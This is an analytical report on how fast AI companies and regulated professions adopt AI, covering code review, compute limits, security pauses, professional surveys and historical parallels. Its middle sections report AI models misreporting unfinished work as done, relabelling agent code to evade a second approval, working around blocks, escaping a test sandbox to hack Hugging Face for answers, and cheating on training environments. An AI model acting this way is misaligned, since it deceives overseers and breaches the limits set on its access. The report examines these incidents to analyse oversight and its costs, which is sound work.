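In these tests, most of the remaining limits came from the agents' ability. The agents in the two NeurIPS projects could change direction without anyone's approval and had money left over, yet they kept pursuing weak ideas. Epoch AI's agents also had plenty of computing power. Anthropic's experience suggests the same limit. Several employees had worked full time for months on problems such as models giving wrong information and missing key points, and the company did not expect more feedback or better instructions to solve these problems in general.

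Checking is harder to classify. When a researcher repeats Claude's experiment before believing the result, the delay comes mainly from the model's unreliability, because checking is sensible while models still report unfinished work as finished. If researchers kept checking just as thoroughly after these errors had become rare, the delay would come from distrust, which is a form of friction. Some of OpenAI's interventions may have been unnecessary, but its figures do not count those separately.

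Habit seems to matter less, since some of METR's developers would not work without AI even when paid to. Integration may matter more, because four of the 18 Anthropic staff thought better surrounding software might let Mythos Preview replace a junior researcher. A shortage of computing power would slow research even if the models were perfect and staff adopted them at once.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that by late November 2026, AI was proposing and testing its own ideas in some projects, but people still set priorities and judged the results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models may be better at this than the models tested. Based on the published evidence, though, AI companies already adopt AI for engineering with little delay, but AI cannot yet do open-ended research.

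The more AI progress requires judgement, the more AI's inability to choose good research problems slows it. Anthropic shares Clark's view that most advances are routine, so AI could speed up progress even if it never learned to choose problems well. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the leaders of the NeurIPS study also expect quick gains where success is easy to measure, such as making models cheaper to run, but they doubt that these gains alone would lead to explosive progress.

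## What slows adoption inside AI companies?

AI companies can start using a new model without a licence or a contract, but their staff still have to check its work, find computing power for the experiments it writes and stop it from damaging the company's systems. Heavy use of AI makes several of these problems worse. Companies also restrict themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training for weeks because of what their agents had done.

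### Reviewing code

Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Before code enters a shared codebase, a colleague usually reads it to look for mistakes. Engineers at Anthropic now merge eight times as much code as in 2024, so an engineer who spent an hour a day on review then would need eight hours a day to read it all at the same speed.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this is a real gain, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, which also take time to check.

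Some code written by agents needs more human approval than code written by people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a session in which a change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. The model tried to relabel the code as the user's own work, which would have reduced the requirement to one, but a permission check stopped it. In nine of the 886 everyday uses that Anthropic examined, the model worked around a block instead of stopping. Such cases are a good reason to keep the second approval, even though it slows work down.

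By contrast, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team grew from three engineers to seven and merged about 1,500 changes in five months. People could not test the product fast enough, so the team gave the agents ways to run it, read its logs and record videos of bugs. Agents also took over almost all of the code review. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, teams lose more by waiting than by having to correct mistakes.

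One OpenAI team estimates that it built a product with AI in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. But the product was still in testing, and a bug would mostly have inconvenienced a few hundred colleagues. Another OpenAI team maintains a data analysis tool for more than 5,000 employees, and a person still reviews every change to it, according to the online publication Every.

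### Work that only looks finished

Checking a model's work takes longer when its wrong reports look just like its correct ones. An Anthropic employee asked Mythos 5 to monitor a software release. A few minutes in, the model reported no errors, and an hour later it still reported no reason to reverse the release. It had been searching for one kind of error while 77,000 of another kind accumulated. After the problem was discovered, the model underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20. It also linked the incident to an alert, but the employee noticed that the alert had gone off before the release and questioned the link.

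In another session, Mythos 5 reported a security flaw based on a test it had never run. When the user asked whether there was any proof, the model found that its test session was empty.

In about one use in 55, the model reported work as done or checked when it was not. A researcher who cannot tell which report is false has to check all 55 or accept the risk. Checking them all is easy if each check takes a minute, but it takes a lot of time and computing power if each one means repeating a week-long training experiment.

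### Lost context

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tacit knowledge applies to AI companies as well as hospitals. An agent can't follow a design decision that exists only in a chat thread or one engineer's memory. This was one reason Lopopolo's team made slow progress at first. The team tried putting all its guidance into one large instruction file, but the file crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with about 100 lines listing where agents can find documents stored alongside the code.

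Agents also copied bad patterns from existing code. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It later wrote down its standards as rules and had agents do most of the cleaning.

Written notes help only if the model reads them. Mythos 5 once built a screenshot tool that risked taking over a user's browser during a video meeting, even though its notes from earlier sessions described a working method that the user preferred.

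People lose context too, because they understand less of the code they submit. Emma Tang, who runs a data infrastructure team at OpenAI, told Every that the number of changes proposed to her team had risen five- to tenfold in a year. Many come from colleagues outside engineering, some of whom generate programs for systems they have never learned to use. When one of these programs fails, its author often cannot help. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," Tang said. The time her engineers spend keeping these programs running may offset some of the time their colleagues saved by building them with AI.

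### Computing power and the cost of agents

The supply of chips limits how many experiments a research team can run, however quickly it writes the code. Suppose a team has enough chips for 10 experiments a week, and AI agents raise the number it can prepare from 10 to 40. The team still gets 10 results a week, while the other 30 experiments wait. It benefits only if it chooses better experiments to run or makes each one smaller.

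OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic has a similar problem because its staff now come up with far more new projects, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Analysts disagree about how much the supply of chips limits automated research. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thinks chips might not slow a rapid improvement in AI software until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that this depends on whether computing power and thinking are substitutes or complements, according to Tom's Hardware. A fixed number of chips can support much more research if careful thinking lets a researcher skip nine experiments out of ten, but if every idea needs a large test, faster thinking mostly adds to the ideas waiting to be tested.

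Companies can buy more chips, but they also need data centres to house them. Sightline Climate, a market research firm, estimated that 30% to 50% of the large data centres due to open in 2026 would be late or cancelled, according to Tom's Hardware.

Agents use chips as well, and a chip that is running an agent can't train a model or serve a customer. OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use its models, according to Every, so an engineer can set several agents to work on the same list of bugs without thinking about the cost. Agents can also interfere with one another's work. While monitoring Mythos 5, Anthropic found at least one "multiagent turf war", in which agents with shared resources used aggressive tactics against one another to finish their mathematics problems.

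### Uneven habits and internal secrecy

Habits have changed quickly at OpenAI. Nearly all employees adopted the desktop app for Codex, the company's coding agent, within weeks of the release of GPT-5.5, according to Every. The team behind the data analysis tool noticed the change in its messages. Colleagues used to ask the team to modify the tool. Two months later they were asking whether they could write the change themselves, and four months after that they were sending changes that Codex had written.

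AI use inside these companies is still very uneven. At OpenAI, for example, there is a wide gap between the heaviest users and the median researcher. Some of that gap probably comes from habit, and some comes from differences in their jobs.

Secrecy between teams could slow adoption because an agent can usually read only what its user is allowed to read. If one team hides a training method, other teams' agents cannot build on it and may waste computing power rediscovering it. There is little public evidence of how often this happens.

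Tighter security is better documented. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. An agent that needs something from outside the cluster may have to wait for someone to allow the connection. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers stopped training models to help. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

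### OpenAI's shutdown and pause

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers. They had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure on the way.

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that provides containers for training, which are closed-off software environments where a model can, for example, run code and practise tasks. OpenAI later restored the service with significant extra restrictions. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the next day that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". The company also deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal research prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and restricted researchers' access.

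OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Other research continued, some under stronger controls, but computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment. Until 6 August, most of the computing that still went to models in the class of Astra was for testing the new safety and security measures. OpenAI designated Astra "Critical" in September.

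A second set of restrictions followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers could now run it only in environments with higher security. Over the next week, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while computing for other classes rose by 17.2% and offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. For every 100 chips, the change was approximately this:

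| Models | Before 7 August | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25 | 10 |
| Other classes | 75 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Researchers had found other uses for almost all of the chips that Astra could no longer use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restricting one model may redirect research instead of slowing AI development overall. That would be expected when experiments are already waiting for chips. The July shutdown affected total computing much more because it closed a service that many projects shared.

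However, the number of chips in use is a poor measure of progress. Researchers may learn little about improving the strongest model from experiments on a weaker one, so the August restrictions could have delayed Astra's development by more than the table suggests.

A company can impose this kind of friction within a day, without waiting for a regulator to gather evidence. It can also lift the restriction whenever it likes, and it has strong reasons to do so quickly. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) points out that a company that slows down too much may lose customers to a rival with a better model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

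Outsiders also have to rely on the companies to report what went wrong. In early September, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it, according to Fortune.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

In April, Anthropic stopped part of its work because it was creating reinforcement learning environments faster than people could vet them. These environments are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result, and some have faults that let a model earn a high score by cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one.

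The company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. Even then, reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and a faulty environment stayed in training too long.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks that summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external security tests. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some were still waiting for manual review.

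Vetting training environments carefully may save time later. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to cheat. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, much as OpenAI's models had done. Anthropic does not think faulty environments explain every such incident, but if they cause some, a month of checking could prevent a longer shutdown.

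### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of it eight times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 10, but people still spend the other 20 on review and decisions. The project now takes 30 hours, so it is about 3.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could be at most five times as fast.

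The table adds two variations, again with invented figures.

| Case | AI's part | People's part | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| AI eight times as fast | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours | 3.3 |
| AI instant | 0 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 5 |
| AI eight times as fast, people twice as fast | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 5 |
| AI eight times as fast, 15 extra hours of review | 10 hours | 35 hours | 45 hours | 2.2 |

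Once AI is eight times as fast, doubling the speed of human review helps as much as making the AI infinitely fast. An automated reviewer can therefore be worth more to Anthropic than a model that writes code even faster. The last row shows that a company can easily lose the benefit if agents produce more code than the project needs.

Review also takes up a larger share of the working day after AI arrives, even if nobody does more of it. In the example, the part people do grows from a fifth of the project to two-thirds. Staff may well complain that review has become the main obstacle, when in fact everything else has become faster.

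A researcher could start other projects while the agents work. Each project needs 20 hours of the researcher's time, so they could complete five in 100 hours if the agents could work on all five at once and there were enough chips. The limit is still five times the original output. To get past it, people have to spend less time on each project, either by working faster or by handing more of the decisions to the agents.

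### Which frictions shrink as models improve?

AI is becoming more reliable, at least for engineering, as the rising success rate of Anthropic's coding agent shows. Anthropic also reports that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025, and that many of its staff think it was about as good by May 2026. Better models should also lose less context, since they can search a company's documents and follow their own notes more reliably. But research judgement has improved less. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, which is about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, was not close to replacing its research staff.

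Review could become easier or harder, depending on whether the error rate falls faster than the amount of code rises. If agents submit 1,000 changes and 2% are faulty, reviewers have 20 faulty changes to find. If better agents submit 10,000 changes and 0.5% are faulty, reviewers have 50 to find among ten times as many changes. Venkat Venkataramani, who runs applied infrastructure at OpenAI, told Every that a year's worth of incidents could soon happen in a week. Venkataramani wants to add as many as ten layers of automated checks, and expects engineers to stop reading code and review the plans behind it instead.

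A chip shortage matters more as models improve, because better agents propose more experiments and do more of the work themselves. More efficient training methods would help, but a company with a long queue of experiments will probably use any chips it saves to run more of them.

Security is the clearest example of an obstacle that grows as models become more capable. OpenAI restricted Astra with extra rules that would not have applied to a less capable model. Anthropic says that monitoring models and stopping them from learning to cheat both become harder as models advance, and that its checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. According to Nolan, OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. So although agents can work overnight, someone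 has to be awake to deal with any alerts.

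## Do adoption figures show that regulation makes the difference?

Finance is one of the most heavily regulated industries, yet its workers use AI more than those in most other industries. Most lawyers now use AI every week despite their duties to clients. These figures suggest that regulation isn't the main reason AI companies are ahead of the professions. Rules and liability seem to matter more for what professionals let AI do. For example, few doctors use it to help with diagnosis, and almost no British financial firms let it act on its own. But the difficulty of these tasks, rather than rules or liability, could explain why.

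### Trying AI, using it daily and delegating to it

Surveys count different things as adoption. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. The 53% includes people who have done little more than try it.

Daily AI use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. A year earlier, Gallup found that 76% of technology workers and 58% of finance workers used AI at least a few times a year. The rate in technology was therefore about 1.3 times the rate in finance for use at least a few times a year and 1.5 times for daily use, although the two polls were a year apart.

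Delegating whole tasks is much rarer. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises a survey by two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about agents, 80% had agents that supported people's decisions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

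US businesses are similarly cautious. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to help staff with their tasks. About 10% had AI do a task that an employee previously did, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures delegated work, while surveys of doctors and lawyers mostly measure whether or how often they use AI. Comparing the two would exaggerate or hide the difference between AI companies and the professions, and we can't tell which.

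### The newest surveys

In the table below, the business figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figures by occupation come from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), which pooled four national surveys. The doctors' figures are from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), and the lawyers' are from Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026). The last row is from the UK regulators' survey.

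| Respondents | Date | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | Period ending 3 May 2026 | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | All 19.8%, information 39.7%, finance and insurance 33.9%, retail about 14% |
| About 13,900 US workers | August 2025 to May 2026 | Generative AI "for your job" | Software developers 78.8%, personal financial advisers 79.7% |
| 1,342 US doctors | January to February 2026 | At least one of 17 uses in their practice | Any use 72%, help with diagnosis 17% |
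| Lawyers at law firms | 2026 | AI at work at least once a week | 70% |
| More than 700 lawyers | Published June 2026 | AI at work | 83% |
| 196 UK financial firms | Published October 2026 | The firm uses AI | 86% |

The American Medical Association's headline adoption figure for doctors is 81%, but that includes 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. The survey also found that 35% of doctors used AI daily, but only for personal purposes.

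Surveys of lawyers may overstate AI use, because lawyers interested in AI are more likely to respond. In a Thomson Reuters survey of 1,816 professionals in law, tax, compliance and related fields, 44% used AI several times a day, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). Gallup, which recruits its panel at random, found that 24% of workers in US professional services used AI daily. The two groups differ in other ways, but part of the gap probably comes from who chose to respond.

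Adoption figures also depend on whether a survey counts firms or people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three US surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI, and 78% of the workforce worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right because most firms are small but most people work for large ones.

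The same problem affects the UK figures. In early 2025 a government survey found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, while the financial regulators' 2024 survey found about 75% in finance, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The regulators probably surveyed much larger firms, so the table does not establish that British banks are twice as far along in adopting AI as American information companies.

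AI adoption varies less by industry among very large US firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 50% to 60% of these firms use AI in each of the information, professional services and finance industries. The exact rates are uncertain because only about 10% of the businesses contacted for this part of the Census Bureau's survey responded.

### Why chat logs do not settle the matter

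Researchers have used data on what people ask Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Microsoft's chatbots to estimate AI use by occupation. The method is unreliable because researchers can rarely tell a user's job from a chat log. For example, a lawyer revising a contract and a nurse revising a leaflet both appear to be editing a document.

Bick and colleagues found that classifiers labelled more than 15% of OpenAI chats as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that officially includes that task. When they compared the three companies' data and their own survey, no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. Chat logs also exclude people who don't use AI, so they cannot show what share of doctors or lawyers has adopted it.

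### Does more regulation go with less use?

The amount of regulation doesn't determine how much an industry uses AI. Banks are more regulated than shops, but AI use in finance is well above the national average, while in retail it is below average. Healthcare is close to average. In late 2025, 41% of healthcare workers used AI at work and 25% used it frequently, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* (2026). The figures for all US employees were 46% and 26%.

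The amount of office work in an industry explains this ranking better. AI is more useful for working with reports and data than for stocking shelves or washing patients. Differences within industries also fit this explanation. In Bick and colleagues' surveys, 79.7% of personal financial advisers used generative AI at work, compared with 18.1% of bank tellers. Advisers have stricter duties to customers, but they also spend more of their time on research and writing and have more freedom to choose their tools.

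These occupational figures are rough. The paper's tables include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and at that size a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That may be why 60.7% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry workers appear to use generative AI. The difference between financial advisers and software developers, less than a point, is too small to be meaningful, but the much larger gap between advisers and tellers is harder to dismiss.

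### A two-by-two comparison

AI companies differ from hospitals in their work, staff, models and spending as well as in regulation. A fairer test would vary only one of these differences at a time. The table compares the same kind of work under lighter and heavier rules, using the closest available figures.

| Work | Lighter rules or no outside clients | Heavier rules or outside clients |
|---|---|---|
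| Programming | AI companies: more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. Technology industry: 44% of employees use AI daily. | Banks and hospitals: these surveys give no separate figure for programmers. |
| Professional work | In-house lawyers: 56% use AI at least three times a week. | Lawyers at law firms: 47% use AI at least three times a week. |

Neither AI companies nor ordinary software firms need a licence to write code, so licensing cannot explain any difference in adoption between them. The difference seems large. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff adopted its coding app within weeks, while fewer than half of US technology workers use any AI daily, according to Gallup. Gallup's technology category includes salespeople and support staff, so the gap between programmers at the two kinds of company is probably smaller. In the Sonar survey, the estimated share of code involving AI was about half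 of Anthropic's later figure.

AI companies may adopt AI faster because they get strong models earlier, know those models well and spend heavily on using them. People who join an AI company may also be unusually keen to use AI. The surveys cannot separate these causes, but none of them is a regulation.

The most useful comparison is between programmers in software firms and programmers in banks or hospitals, because their work is similar but their employers are regulated differently. If programmers in banks used AI nearly as much as those elsewhere, the task would matter more than the sector's rules. Bick and colleagues' figure of 78.8% combines software developers from all kinds of employer, so we can't use it to make this comparison. Suppose a fifth of developers work in banks and hospitals. An average of 79% could mean that 79% of developers use AI everywhere, or that 85% do in other firms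 and only 55% in banks and hospitals.

The UK regulators' survey provides limited evidence on whether regulation makes the difference. Financial firms had deployed coding and general productivity agents most widely, while only 16% used agents for automated communications with customers. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers. The same firms, under the same regulators, therefore treat programming very differently from work that directly affects customers.

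This fits the earlier observation that few financial rules apply to a bank's coding assistant. But a bank would be careful with payments even if no law required it, because a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover, whereas programmers can test code before using it.

In-house lawyers need the same licence as lawyers at law firms and owe professional duties to their employer. But they have no outside clients to ask for consent, and they usually don't bill by the hour. Law360 found that in-house lawyers were nine percentage points more likely than lawyers at law firms to use AI at least three times a week.

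That gap is small compared with the pace of change. The share of law firm lawyers who use AI this often rose from 27% to 47% in a year, and at that rate it would reach the current in-house level in about five months. If outside clients and hourly fees cause the gap at all, they may therefore delay frequent use by only months. They could keep lawyers from delegating whole cases to AI for much longer.

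Lawyers can also use a chatbot without waiting for their firm to buy one, though this may put clients' confidential information at risk. The legal software company 8am surveyed 1,300 legal professionals and found that 69% used general-purpose AI for work, but only 46% of firms had adopted it, according to the ABA Journal. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that most firms had no formal AI policy or training programme.

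### Which tasks fall short of predictions?

Bick and colleagues also looked for tasks where people use AI less than its abilities would suggest. They used exposure scores, which are earlier researchers' ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task, to predict the share of workers who would use generative AI for it. They then compared the predicted share with the actual one.

| Task | Predicted use | Actual use |
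|---|---|---|
| Research laws, precedents or other legal data | 27.8% | 50.1% |
| Prepare health or medical documents | 27.8% | 14.6% |
| Order medical tests or procedures | 27.8% | 14.3% |
| Prescribe medical treatments or devices | 25.5% | 4.9% |
| Evaluate patients' or clients' conditions or treatments | 17.9% | 4.2% |
| Estimate the costs of a project | 27.8% | 10.7% |
| Operate office equipment | 18.4% | 4.1% |

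The low figures for clinical tasks are what we would expect if regulation, privacy and liability held doctors and nurses back. Bick and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it. Adoption is also far below the predicted level for estimating project costs, which requires no medical or legal licence. For legal research, adoption is well above the predicted level, even though courts punish lawyers who file invented citations.

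The difference between law and medicine could come from how easily people can check the results. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, while a doctor may not learn for weeks whether a treatment was right. The predictions may also be wrong, since the exposure scores are based on a model with GPT-4's abilities. If the scores overstate what AI can do for a prescriber, some of what looks like friction is AI's inability to do the work.

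### People doing the same task

Regulation generally applies to everyone who does a task, but people who do the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI. Bick and colleagues describe the decision with a simple model, in which a worker uses AI for a task when

productivity gain ≥ task barrier + worker barrier + other barriers

The task barrier includes any rule against entering patients' records into a chatbot, and the worker barrier includes a worker's lack of skill or interest. The last term covers barriers specific to one worker doing one task, as when someone finds AI easy to use for coding but not for brainstorming.

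In the survey data, the task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Some people use AI for nearly everything and others for almost nothing, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, which suggests that using AI for one task makes it easier to start using it for others.

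This result makes habit and skill look more important than the rules for a task. However, differences between workers also include differences between their employers. If one hospital bans chatbots and another provides them, two nurses with the same skills and duties will differ in how much they use them. This will appear in the model as a difference between workers, even though the first hospital may have banned chatbots because of privacy law.

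### What people say is holding them back

When the American Medical Association asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust and adoption, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, more than any other action. Monitoring products after release came second on average, followed by more oversight of AI medical devices. The ranking supports the view that uncertainty about liability slows adoption. But none of the choices relaxed a rule, so the answers cannot show whether doctors would use more AI with less regulation. Many seem to want more oversight before they trust the tools.

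UK banks and insurers gave their regulators a similar message at meetings in late 2025. They broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that firms' own cautious risk departments and traditional ways of checking models were slowing deployment. Those departments exist partly to satisfy regulators, so their caution partly reflects the rules. Firms may also hesitate to criticise a regulator at its own meeting.

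Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* reports that the time needed to vet tools and arrange training and governance, rather than reluctance among lawyers, has slowed adoption at the law firm BCLP. The main reason US businesses give for not planning to use AI is that it does not apply to what they do.

### How to isolate the effect of regulation

The surveys above compare groups that differ in many ways, so they cannot establish how much regulation slows adoption. Comparing states does not help much either. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18.9% of North Carolina's businesses used AI, against 17.9% nationally, and rates across southeastern states differed by only a few percentage points. Most of these businesses are outside medicine and law, and every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so none can serve as an unregulated comparison.

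A better method is to compare a place that changes a rule with similar places that do not:

effect of the change = change in AI use where the rule changed − change in AI use elsewhere

Suppose a state relaxes its limits on legal advice from software, and the share of residents who use AI for legal problems rises from 10% to 25%. In similar states that kept their limits, it rises from 10% to 20%. The estimated effect of relaxing the limits is 5 percentage points, because the other 10 points of the increase would probably have happened anyway. The estimate would be too high if the state had relaxed its rules because its residents were already unusually interested in AI.

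Some of the recent changes described earlier would suit this method:

- Colorado's September 2025 policy of not prosecuting some developers of legal-help tools. Researchers would need to measure the public's use of such tools, since lawyers could already use AI.
- The FDA's January 2026 decision to stop regulating some software that gives a single recommendation. Researchers could count new products of this kind and compare them with similar products that still need clearance.
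- The April 2026 bank guidance. Researchers could compare banks just above and just below its $30 billion mark, which should otherwise be much alike, but only for older kinds of model, because the guidance excludes generative AI.

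## Have other industries automated their own production first?

Some industries have, even where no regulator was holding their customers back. General Electric ran its own factory on electric motors in the early 1890s, when steam still powered most American industry. But other producers were slow to use their own technology, and using it in-house early did not always make it improve faster.

### Steam engines and cheap coal

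Thomas Newcomen's first working steam engine began pumping water out of a mine near Dudley Castle, in the English Midlands, in 1712. It burned so much coal that it was a poor choice for most businesses, but coal mines could run it on slack, small pieces of coal that sold for very little. About half of the Newcomen engines stood at coal mines, according to EBSCO's *Steam Engine is Developed*.

Mine owners generally bought their steam engines rather than inventing them, so they were early users of a technology that ran on their product. They still benefited as engines spread. Technics History's *The Triumvirate* (2021) describes a circle in which engines drained the mines, the coal smelted iron, and some of the iron went into more engines. The circle stayed small for a long time. Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines used only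 a tenth of England's coal by 1800. Other uses, mainly heating, must therefore explain most of the growth in mining.

The ironmaster John Wilkinson is a closer parallel to an AI company, because he made a vital part of the engines he used. Around 1775 he built a mill that bored iron cylinders with unprecedented accuracy. The success of James Watt's more efficient engine depended on it, according to Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*. One of Watt's first large engines then blew air into Wilkinson's furnaces. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, expected neighbouring ironmasters to order engines if this one worked, according to Spartacus Educational's *John Wilkinson*. Engines were still sold mainly for pumping, but Wilkinson also wanted them to drive forge hammers and rolling mills, and he had a rotary engine at his Bradley works by 1783 (Co-Curate's *John Wilkinson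 (1728–1808)*).

Cheap fuel later made coal mines slow to adopt better engines. Watt's engine used much less coal than Newcomen's, but mines with plenty of slack (small, low-value coal) gained little from that, and many kept buying Newcomen engines. Saving fuel mattered more to the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which had to bring coal from Wales by sea. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, reports that Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801 and charged a third of the savings on fuel.

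Cornish engineers had their own ideas for improvements, but Watt's broad patent let the partners threaten or sue anyone who tried them. The patent expired in 1800. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and performance of local engines, so that everyone could copy what worked. A year later Richard Trevithick installed a high-pressure engine and left the design unpatented. By the early 1840s, the average Cornish engine did roughly three times as much work per ton of coal as when the reports began. The greatest fuel savings therefore came from mines that had no coal of their own, after the leading producer had lost control of the technology.

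### Machine tools and users who innovate

A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal into precise shapes, including the parts of other machine tools. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe for cutting accurate screws. A long screw inside the lathe guided the cutting tool, so a more accurate screw made a more accurate lathe, which could cut better screws. But the lathe also copied the errors in its own screw, so Maudslay had to correct them by other means before he could make the next lathe more accurate.

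Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* describes how many early American machine builders began as workshops inside textile mills and gun factories. They made equipment for their own factory and only later sold it to others. Making guns, sewing machines and bicycles required similar cutting and grinding, so a tool that solved a problem in one industry soon spread to the next. Brown and Sharpe built machine tools and used them to make sewing machines. Thomson's *Machine Tool Development in the United States* uses the company's records to show that firms that used new tools also trained people who went on to invent more.

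Eric von Hippel (2005), in *Democratizing Innovation*, explains why firms develop such things for themselves. He calls a firm a user if it expects to benefit from using an innovation and a manufacturer if it expects to benefit from selling it. Boeing is a manufacturer of aircraft, but it is a user of the metal-forming machines it develops for its own factories. Two problems discourage such a firm from hiring a supplier:

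- Information about what the firm needs is "sticky", meaning that it is costly to pass on. The people who do the work know things about it that they would struggle to write in a specification.
- The supplier has its own interests. It would rather reuse parts and methods it already has than learn a new one for a single customer.

The innovators are often what von Hippel calls lead users, who have a need before most of the market does and expect to gain a lot from a solution. Their ideas can spread quickly. In 1978 a windsurfer in Hawaii remembered an experimental board with footstraps and tried using it for jumps. Within a day or two, others in a group of about ten had put straps on their own boards. They didn't need anyone's permission, and the risk of injury was mostly to themselves.

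BBVA OpenMind's *innovation by users* reports that users developed about 80% of the most important innovations in scientific instruments and most of the major ones in semiconductor processing. The figures show who invented something, not how soon a producer used its own product, so they support only part of the comparison with AI companies. They suggest that a company will build especially good tools for work it does itself. An AI company is a lead user in AI research, but it has no such advantage in medicine, where hospitals hold most of the knowledge that is hard to transfer.

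A firm with no background in a technology can become a producer of it by first building it for its own use. The British catering company J. Lyons wanted a computer for its office work and could not buy a suitable one, so it built its own, called LEO. From November 1951, LEO calculated the value of the company's bakery output. Three years later, Lyons set up a business to sell computers to other firms.

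### Software, robots and chips

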